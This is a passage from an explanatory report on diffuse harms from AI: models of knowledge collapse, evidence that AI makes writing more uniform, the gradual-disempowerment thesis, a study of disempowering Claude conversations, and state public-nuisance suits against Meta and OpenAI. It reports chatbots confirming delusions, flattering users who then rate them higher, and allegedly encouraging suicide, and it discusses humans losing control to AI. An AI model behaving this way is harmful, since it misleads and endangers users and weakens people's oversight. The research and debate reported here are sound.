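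The damage also depends on when the person has to make a decision. An effect that fades within a month may do no damage if they have nothing to decide until next year, but even a brief effect can do damage if the conversation takes place an hour before they sign a contract.

Investigators also need a reason to set aside what users say about themselves. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) discuss people who have long or emotionally important conversations with chatbots. They accept that some users are seriously harmed, but object that institutions treat users' accounts of their own experience as a symptom of confusion without first showing that the users are confused. Assuming that anyone a chatbot persuades has been manipulated would be a similar mistake.

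### How shared knowledge could collapse

A society could lose knowledge even if nobody manipulated anyone and every individual used AI sensibly. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use an economic model to show how. Their argument is purely theoretical.

In the model, people need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, matters only in the case at hand. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor may observe every symptom and still be unable to treat a disease they do not understand.

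They also assume that the same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case works out what is wrong with the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor's reward comes from helping the patient, so the benefit to others doesn't affect how much effort the doctor makes.

An AI system then starts giving doctors accurate advice about individual cases. They put less effort into each case, because that effort now improves their decisions less. At first, their decisions may well be better than before. But the profession also learns less, and its existing knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.

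The model tracks the stock of general knowledge with a simple equation. Let X be the present stock, L the amount that the community's learning adds and D the rate at which the world changes. The next period's stock is then:

1 / (D + 1 / (X + L))

Suppose D is 0.1, X is 5 and L is 5. The next period's stock is again 5, so learning exactly replaces what becomes outdated. If AI advice halves L to 2.5, the stock falls to about 4.3. It would settle at 3.9 if learning stayed at 2.5, but in the model learning declines further, because people with less general knowledge get less out of studying a particular case and so make even less effort.

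How far knowledge declines depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, the stock of knowledge settles at a lower level but does not disappear. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, a society that starts with too little general knowledge will end up with none. Once AI advice becomes accurate enough, every such society will end up with none, however much it had at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. People would still receive excellent advice about their own situations, but they would lack the general knowledge needed to use it.

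In the model, more accurate AI therefore makes people better off only up to a point. Acemoglu and colleagues consider rules that would deliberately make AI advice less precise. They also find that sharing human knowledge more effectively always helps.

This would be an unusually pure case of diffuse harm. Each user chooses to rely on AI because it helps them, and most of the harm falls on people who come later.

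It is unclear whether this will happen. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how strongly effort responds to AI, although their conclusion depends on it. Professional standards and curiosity may keep people learning. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where compulsory training sets a minimum. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and so add to public knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that Acemoglu and colleagues' model treats generations as identical, with no overlap between them. In reality, older people can pass on what they know.

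Another doubtful assumption is that AI contributes no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension of the model, where AI produces some new knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it as long as AI cannot fully replace human discovery. AI systems already produce new knowledge in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. This is harder in fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive. AI may also help people pool what they know, and if it does this well enough, knowledge no longer necessarily dwindles in the model as AI improves.

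### Evidence that public knowledge is shrinking or converging

The closest thing to a test of the theory comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi describe how del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about topics that ChatGPT covers well.

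Fewer public questions do not necessarily mean less knowledge because, as Kallel and El Louadi note, programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats. Shared knowledge may still be lost, since a solution in a private chat does not help the next programmer unless someone publishes it or an AI company uses it for training. To show a loss, researchers would need to find that programmers now solve unfamiliar problems less often, or more slowly, than they would have if the public discussions had continued.

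There is also evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories also resembled each other more. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar result from the MIT study of essay writing, in which people who used ChatGPT wrote more similar essays. Individual writers in the story experiment gained, so they would have nothing to complain about, even though the stories as a whole became less varied.

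A related theoretical paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that relying on a single source can make knowledge worse as well as more uniform. It compares specialised AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data with one global system. In its model, replacing the specialised systems with the global one makes people learn less about at least one thing.

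The accuracy of AI answers is easier to measure. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found problems with sources in 31% and major problems with accuracy, including invented or outdated information, in 20%.

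These figures describe the assistants of 2025 and do not measure what the public believes. Some problems might mislead readers who never check, but an answer that only lacks a source might still give them an accurate idea of the news. A study of harm would have to test what people knew after using an assistant and compare them with similar people who had used a search engine, read a newspaper or ignored the news. Even the newspaper readers may have read text written by AI. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles.

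AI also gives people access to knowledge that they would otherwise struggle to get. Even an imperfect answer may be a large improvement for someone who has no expert to ask. Marchal and colleagues expect AI to make specialised subjects more accessible and to adapt explanations to individual learners. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which customer-support staff resolved problems faster with an AI assistant, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. That study measured productivity, not what the workers knew or what they added to public knowledge.

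Convergence can be an improvement too. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made more similar decisions and, where there was a correct answer, more accurate ones. But a group can lose its ability to correct mistakes even as each member becomes better informed. Suppose 100 people each get 20% of factual questions wrong, but make their mistakes independently. On almost every question, most of them are right and can correct the others. Now suppose they all rely on one assistant that is wrong 5% of the time. Each person makes far fewer mistakes, but on 5% of questions all 100 are wrong in the same way, and none of them is in a position to notice. A researcher who measured only average accuracy would see the improvement and miss this loss.

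## Showing that people are losing influence over institutions

People could lose influence over the institutions that govern them even if they keep their skills and hold accurate beliefs. For example, a town's voters might be well informed, but their council might follow an AI system's recommendations regardless of what the voters say.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, is the best-known account of how people across a whole civilisation could lose influence over their institutions. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Today's evidence can test only parts of the argument, because it predicts what would happen once AI can do most of what people do.

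### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests at least to some extent, partly because people influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that institutions have always needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and most customers have money to spend because they work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order.

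Cultures depend on people too, since ideas need someone to hold them and pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the damage such ideologies can do.

AI could weaken all of these constraints. If it did most of the work, households would earn less in wages, so firms would have less reason to make what households want. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education, and one with automated surveillance and weapons would worry less about police refusing orders. AI systems could also write and circulate ideas among themselves, so a harmful ideology could persist without human followers. Elections and strikes might continue, but strikes would achieve little if employers could manage without the strikers.

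Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but wrongly states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries whose rulers have shared much of the oil wealth while giving citizens little say in government, so they better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may be comfortable or even grow richer as their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

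Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failing institution can spread harm to a healthy one as easily as the healthy one can restrain it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have enough to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

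### How sensible decisions could add up

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits buys an AI system that handles claims faster, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes than its staff. Claimants are pleased to get their money sooner, and the minister is pleased with the savings. The agency does not replace experienced officials when they retire. Ten years later, nobody there knows the rules well enough to question the system's decisions. A minister who wants to change the policy has to rely on the system to predict the effects, even though nobody chose this outcome or broke a law.

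Competition makes such decisions harder to resist. A firm that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a country that leaves military decisions to soldiers may fear a rival that automates them. Expectations add to the pressure, because if young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

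The pattern resembles Kernohan's example of car exhaust, in which no single driver does noticeable damage. Here, though, the people who lose influence also help cause that loss. The claimants wanted faster payments, and customers may prefer the cheaper firm.

Nobody can add up the effects, either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or agreed objectives, and defines humanity's control over its future as a collective capacity "to set and reset goals". By that definition, delegating a task to AI does not reduce people's control as long as they can still take the task back or change its purpose.

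### Whether ownership, votes and law would be enough

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people do not need wages to have economic power. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who would be people. They could have AI invest on their behalf, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would also still influence culture by choosing what to pay for.

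Davidson accepts that this could leave wealth and power in very few hands. But he sees little reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too, unless AI systems were pursuing aims of their own. He guesses that well-behaved AI leaving all humans powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This objection matters a great deal to someone worried about human extinction but less to an ordinary citizen, because almost the whole population is disempowered even if a few hundred owners and officials keep their power. Whether a small group has gained power could still affect a legal claim, because a defendant is easier to identify in that case than in a general drift.

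It is also uncertain whether ownership would protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), who notes that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state willing to enforce them. Formal authority can outlast real influence. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example is limited because English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

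Votes may protect people who have little economic value to the state. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has remained democratic while its government receives large oil revenues, so another source of income does not by itself make a state unresponsive. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs workers, officials and soldiers. Nobody has seen how elections work in a country whose government needs hardly anyone, so past cases can neither rule out nor confirm the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

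In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI systems, with plenty of checks and balances, and sees no reason why the AIs of rival countries would collude against humans. The point about collusion doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the harm to come from competition between separate actors. Cowen's question about control is harder to dismiss, because ordinary people have never had much influence over most institutions. A fair baseline is therefore the limited influence they had before AI, rather than an ideal democracy.

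Others doubt that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback effect makes matters worse. But people who expect to lose their jobs or their influence may organise, and Jedlička expects conflicts and reversals along the way. Kulveit and colleagues do not rule out resistance. They recommend measures such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but warn that countries that forgo the benefits of AI may fall behind others. Davidson thinks a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. They would have to notice it while they still had enough influence to act.

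Handing over decisions to AI may also be good for people. Davidson argues that AI systems that reliably served human interests could govern better than selfish or incompetent humans. More delegation is therefore not enough to show that people have lost influence. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice has not lost control of their life, particularly if they can change doctors.

### What conversations with Claude show

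The largest study of disempowerment so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

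They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot.
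- **Value judgement distortion:** the user asks the AI to decide what is right or who is a good person. In a severe case, the user trusts only the AI's moral guidance.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner, down to the emojis and the time to send it.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion at this rate. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

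The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or taken other serious steps because of them. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some wrote "It wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people may never return to the chat to say what happened. But errors could also make the rates too high. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of about 0.05% from those errors alone.

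In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but those in which users had acted against their values scored well below average. This fits the finding of Cheng and colleagues that people trusted a flattering chatbot more. Training an AI only on such ratings might make the problem worse. But when Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the replies people will favour, choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

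The proportion of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect changes in Claude, in who chose to leave ratings or in how willing users were to discuss personal problems, and the researchers could not tell which. They studied only Claude, looked at each conversation separately and had no comparison group without AI. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have relied on a friend or a horoscope.

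None of these figures measures influence over institutions. A resident might use Claude to understand a planning proposal and write an objection that says exactly what she thinks. The study would count her as fully empowered, but if the council ignores all objections, she has no influence. A man who lets Claude write all his love letters could count as disempowered even if his government is very responsive. Sharma and colleagues recognise that institutional disempowerment is a different and more permanent problem. They suggest the two may be linked because people working with AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that does not reflect their own values, but they did not test this.

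### What labour's share of income can show

Kulveit and colleagues propose labour's share of the economy as one of their indicators for institutions. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income, as the Main Street Independent (2026) reports in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*.

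Most of the decline came before today's AI systems. The same share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), which accounts for 6.6 of the 8.4 percentage points lost. A different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, as Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers*. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline.

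The 1.8-point fall in the latest year is unusually fast, and AI may have contributed to it. But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (September 2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. To isolate AI's effect, economists would have to compare firms or industries that adopted it early with similar later adopters.

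The direction of causation is also uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because the economy needs their work less. But the labour economist Harry Holzer told Fortune (February 2026) that part of the long shift of income away from workers came from their loss of political power. If Holzer is right, workers lost some of their influence before they lost the income.

Even a fall in labour's share of income that AI had clearly caused would not show that people were losing influence, because income and influence are different things. Labour's share could drop to 30% in a country where everyone received dividends from a public AI fund and voters still regularly removed governments. It could also stay at 50% while well-paid officials approved whatever an AI system recommended. High wages would not disprove the thesis either, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and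 colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

They also propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, the share of popular content it produces, and its role in courts and policymaking. Most of these would measure how much AI does, not whether people can still overrule it. The estimate that AI wrote all or part of 9% of new US news articles has the same weakness, since human editors may have decided what every one of those articles said.

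Expert opinion cannot show that people are losing influence over institutions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts put the centralisation of power among the five most severe over the next five years, but this was a forecast, and it concerned power becoming concentrated in a few hands rather than everyone losing it.

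### What would count for or against the thesis

A better test would measure whether institutions still respond to people. Suppose 100 councils adopt an AI planning system and 100 similar councils do not. Beforehand, both groups changed 30% of their proposals after residents objected. Two years later, the figure is 18% in the councils with AI and 28% in the others. The system would appear to have reduced the rate by about ten percentage points. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the proposals had improved and so needed fewer changes. They could ask independent planners to judge a sample of objections without knowing which council had received them, then compare how often each group had rejected good objections.

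That would show a loss of influence, but not that it happened for the reason Kulveit and colleagues give. Their explanation would gain support if the loss was greatest where councils had come to depend least on local people's work and taxes, and lose support if governments that drew a growing share of their revenue from AI companies remained just as responsive to voters. To learn whether the problem spreads, researchers would have to follow particular cases and see, for example, whether companies that replaced their workers then won weaker labour laws, or whether voters and courts stopped them.

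Investigators would also need to find out whether people could reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Parliament could test this by ordering the benefits agency to stop using the AI system. If officials were handling claims themselves a year later, parliament would still have control of the agency. If the agency could not comply because nobody remembered how to assess a claim, parliament would have kept its legal authority over the agency but lost the practical ability to use it.

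## Public health and public nuisance

A state can sometimes sue over a loss that no resident could sue over alone. In the United States, it can do this by claiming a public nuisance, as states and cities have done against polluters, paint companies and drug manufacturers. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge applied the same law to social media. Florida and California are now using it against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Florida argues that ChatGPT damages public health partly by causing "cognitive decline".

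### What a state has to prove

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a polluted stream. The pollution is a public nuisance if anyone may fish in the stream and it kills the fish. It is not a public nuisance merely because it stops fifty or a hundred landowners from using the water on their own land, since each of them has lost a private right.

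A public nuisance claim suits diffuse harm because the state sues on behalf of everyone who shares a public right, such as the right to fish. The state does not have to name any angler or show what each would have caught. It must prove that the right is public, that the interference is unreasonable and that the defendant substantially contributed to it. Under the Restatement, an interference may be unreasonable if it seriously affects public health or safety, if a statute forbids the conduct, or if the damage is lasting and the defendant knows about it.

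The usual remedy is abatement, a court order that ends or reduces the nuisance. Abatement deals with present and future harm, so a user who had already lost a skill would receive no compensation. But a court may make the defendant pay for programmes that undo the damage, such as treatment or retraining.

Some states define nuisance more broadly than the fishing example suggests. New Mexico's statute covers anything a person knowingly does without lawful authority that affects "any number of citizens" and injures "public health, safety, morals or welfare". In 1940 the state's Supreme Court held that an unqualified person who practised medicine could be a public nuisance because the health of a whole community was at risk, even though no river, road or other shared property was involved.

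### Lead paint and opioids

American courts disagree about whether a company can create a public nuisance by selling a product. Lawsuits over lead paint, which can damage children's brains, had opposite results in two states. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The companies argued that each should be liable only for its own contribution. The court held that their promotions only had to be a substantial factor in creating the hazard, and it approved a fund to pay for removing it. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

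Rhode Island's Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim in 2008. It accepted that lead paint had poisoned many children, but it limited the term "public right" to things the whole public shares, such as air and water. It considered a child's right not to be poisoned at home a private right, even if many children held it. The companies also no longer controlled the paint when it harmed the children.

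Opioid painkillers divided the courts again. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered the drug company Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards ending the state's addiction crisis. The state's Supreme Court overturned the order in 2021. It held that making and selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer loses control of its product after selling it, and that nuisance law could make companies liable for their products for ever.

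Ohio's Supreme Court reached the same result in 2024 for a narrower reason. Two counties had won about $650 million from pharmacy chains, but the court held that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims arising from the sale of a product. Opioid nuisance claims have so far survived in West Virginia, where a federal appeal court concluded in 2025 that state law allows a judge to make opioid distributors fund efforts to repair the harm. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites that decision when discussing what New Mexico could demand from Meta.

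An AI company would find it hard to use Oklahoma's objection about lack of control. A drug manufacturer cannot recall a pill that a patient has swallowed, but OpenAI controls ChatGPT while people are using it and can change how it responds to all of them. The other two objections apply to chatbots as much as to drugs.

### How New Mexico won against Meta

New Mexico's Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In the first part of the case, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided whether Meta had created a public nuisance and, if so, what the company should do about it.

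The jury found 75,000 violations in March 2026 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used them if it had, but they did not have to identify any of these people. A single plaintiff who sued Meta and YouTube for negligence did have to prove her own injury. A Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million, also in March 2026, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports.

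Biedscheid ruled on the nuisance claim on 6 August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to limit the remedies he could order. It argued that a court may tell a factory to stop polluting and clean up, but may not close it or make it treat illnesses it did not cause. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, their content and advertising as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution.

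Meta also argued that its platforms were private services and that the state had merely bundled together many individual injuries. Biedscheid answered that the harm had spread to shared institutions. Teachers had described classes disrupted by Instagram, and a child psychiatrist had described suicidal children sleeping in hospital corridors while they waited for a bed. Police officers needed a warrant to open about three-quarters of Meta's reports of suspected child abuse in the state, because no human at the company had reviewed them. Biedscheid also held that Meta had injured public health, which is enough for a public nuisance under New Mexico law even without damage to a shared resource.

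The reasoning about schools and hospitals could matter a great deal for AI because it lets a state treat private losses as a public harm by showing that they overload a public service. Rhode Island's Supreme Court would probably have called the same teenagers' injuries private.

### How the judge dealt with cause

Much of the evidence on cause was statistical. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science who testified for the state, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with at least one problem, which implies that roughly 48% of all children had one.

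Nobody could say which of the 480 were among the 100, and each had only about a one-in-five chance of being one of them, which would not normally be enough to win an individual claim. The state avoided this difficulty because it only had to prove the effect on the population. The same approach could work for the Polish colonoscopy patients, whose doctors may have missed more growths after getting used to an AI tool.

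In his estimate, Ward treated the links he found between social media and poor mental health as causal. He adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. Three experts for Meta testified that research had not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid thought they had considered too narrow a range of evidence. He added that, even leaving aside Ward's percentages, features that encourage teenagers to stay online at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and loss of sleep.

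The estimate also covered all social media, but only Meta was on trial. A 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Following the California paint ruling, Biedscheid held that other companies' contributions did not excuse Meta as long as its own was substantial. He relied partly on teachers and officials who said that Instagram caused more trouble in schools than other platforms.

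Meta pointed out that poverty, violence and many other things damage children's mental health in New Mexico. Biedscheid replied with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, which makes someone who injures an unusually fragile person responsible for the whole injury. By that reasoning, teenagers who were already vulnerable were still entitled to protection from further harm.

### What the judge ordered and what he refused

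Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, in addition to the jury's penalties. Treatment accounts for $420 million of this, screening for $90 million, and awareness and prevention for $33 million. The remaining $24 million pays for referrals and for running and evaluating the programme.

The state had sought much more, a $3.7 billion mental health remedy that Meta said exceeded the court's authority (MLex, *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*). The state's plan would have lasted fifteen years, but Biedscheid limited the fund to five because a longer plan would have treated harms that did not yet exist. He also refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics. Meta was liable even though other companies shared the blame, but he reduced the total to account for their part.

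Biedscheid's orders for the platforms apply to users in New Mexico. Meta must hide "like" counts from under-18s by default, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and limit their combined use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. It must also prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with under-18s. Meta had expressed surprise that young people did not use the chatbots as intended, but Biedscheid held that such misuse was foreseeable and even to be expected.

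The judge did not order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, although he had found that they could trap users in harmful loops. He called the changes the state had requested "vague and aspirational", with no measurable standard for Meta to meet. He compared ordering them to taking over a factory's management to control its pollution. He also thought that they would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 had not blocked the nuisance claim, because the claim concerned the platforms' design, but an order about algorithms would have changed how Meta displayed users' posts.

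Biedscheid left autoplay and endless scrolling in place partly because other platforms use them too, and he had power over only one company. If Meta alone had to remove them, it could lose users to competitors, and children might be no safer. He thought rules for the whole industry should come from the legislature or the executive. In the meantime, Meta must regularly show users information about the risks and fund an educational campaign.

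This left much of the alleged cause in place. In his comparison, the factory had to pay for treatment and put up warning signs but could keep some of its most harmful machinery. In ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley welcomed several of the measures but was disappointed by the omissions. A state that sued over a flattering chatbot might face a similar problem, because the most useful order would change what the chatbot tells people.

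Meta said it would appeal, so higher courts may reject the factory comparison or reduce the fund. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Torrez called the judgment "historic", according to News From The States, but complained that decades-old laws still limited his ability to protect children online. The ruling comes from a trial court, so judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

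New Mexico has since won a far larger sum from Meta without relying on nuisance. In October 2026, in a separate case about Facebook users' data, a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for breaking consumer protection laws, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports.

### Florida's claim of cognitive decline

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, helped people plan violent attacks and made teenagers dependent on it. These alleged harms concern health and safety in the ordinary sense, but his allegation about thinking skills is harder to classify that way.

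In the complaint, Uthmeier first alleges that users "have lost critical thinking skills". He later makes the stronger claim that relying on ChatGPT causes "physiological" harm, citing the MIT study of brain activity during essay writing, several studies of reasoning and a report from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. He takes the idea of a decline "more commonly associated with aging brains" from the Brookings report.

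The language then becomes more medical and more certain. The gross negligence claim lists "cognitive decline" alongside addiction, suicide and violence. The fraud claim alleges that Florida's minors have already "suffered" it. The nuisance claim alleges that OpenAI should have foreseen it, among other harms, and that the company's conduct "has harmed public health".

The evidence does not justify treating lost skills as a medical condition. Some of the studies measured how people performed while using AI, which reveals little about what they could do without it. In one, students who researched a question with ChatGPT gave weaker reasons for their recommendations than students who used a search engine. Another concerned doctors who relied too heavily on AI when making a diagnosis. A third, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked office workers about their own mental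 effort, and its title describes the reductions they reported as "self-reported".

The MIT study is also weak evidence, given the objections Stanković and colleagues raised. Uthmeier emphasises that 83% of the ChatGPT users could not remember a passage they had just written, but that was 15 of only 18 people. They were also adults, whereas much of the complaint is about teenagers.

The word "decline" is also a problem because doctors use "cognitive decline" to mean a worsening of memory, reasoning or other mental abilities, as in dementia. A student who uses a chatbot and improves more slowly than classmates who don't may have suffered a serious loss without any decline in ability.

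Uthmeier could make a stronger argument about learning. The Turkish experiment, in which students who practised with a chatbot did worse on a later unaided exam, is better evidence than the brain scans. A state could add results from its own schools, as New Mexico did with its mental health survey. Florida's nuisance claim alleges "severe economic costs" but gives no figure for them.

Florida may produce better evidence before trial than its complaint contains. It could also win without proving cognitive decline. If a judge found that ChatGPT was a public nuisance because it endangered public health by encouraging suicide, the court would not need to decide whether a loss of thinking skills is also a nuisance. A victory on that ground would not establish that the law recognizes deskilling as a harm.

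Florida case law is another obstacle. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeal court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun manufacturers and held that courts could not use injunctions to regulate an industry. OpenAI could argue that Uthmeier is asking for such an injunction.

### The other state suits against OpenAI

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) say the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Most of the examples involve physical danger, such as suicide, violence and bad medical advice. The states also allege harm to critical thinking, but this is a smaller part of their case.

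A deception claim avoids some of the difficulties in Florida's nuisance claim. Suppose OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for learning while it had evidence that students who used it learned less. A state could argue that the statement was misleading without proving that learning less is an illness or that education is a public right. The penalties might be large, because the law can count each deceived customer as a violation. But the claim would protect people only from being misled about the loss, so a company that gave an honest warning could go on selling the same product.

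According to Bernard and Hendrix, many of the claims resemble those that state attorneys general made against Meta, which reached a settlement in August. A settlement can bring money and new safeguards, but it leaves no ruling on whether the legal theory was sound. If OpenAI settles too, it may remain unclear whether lost thinking skills belong in such a case.

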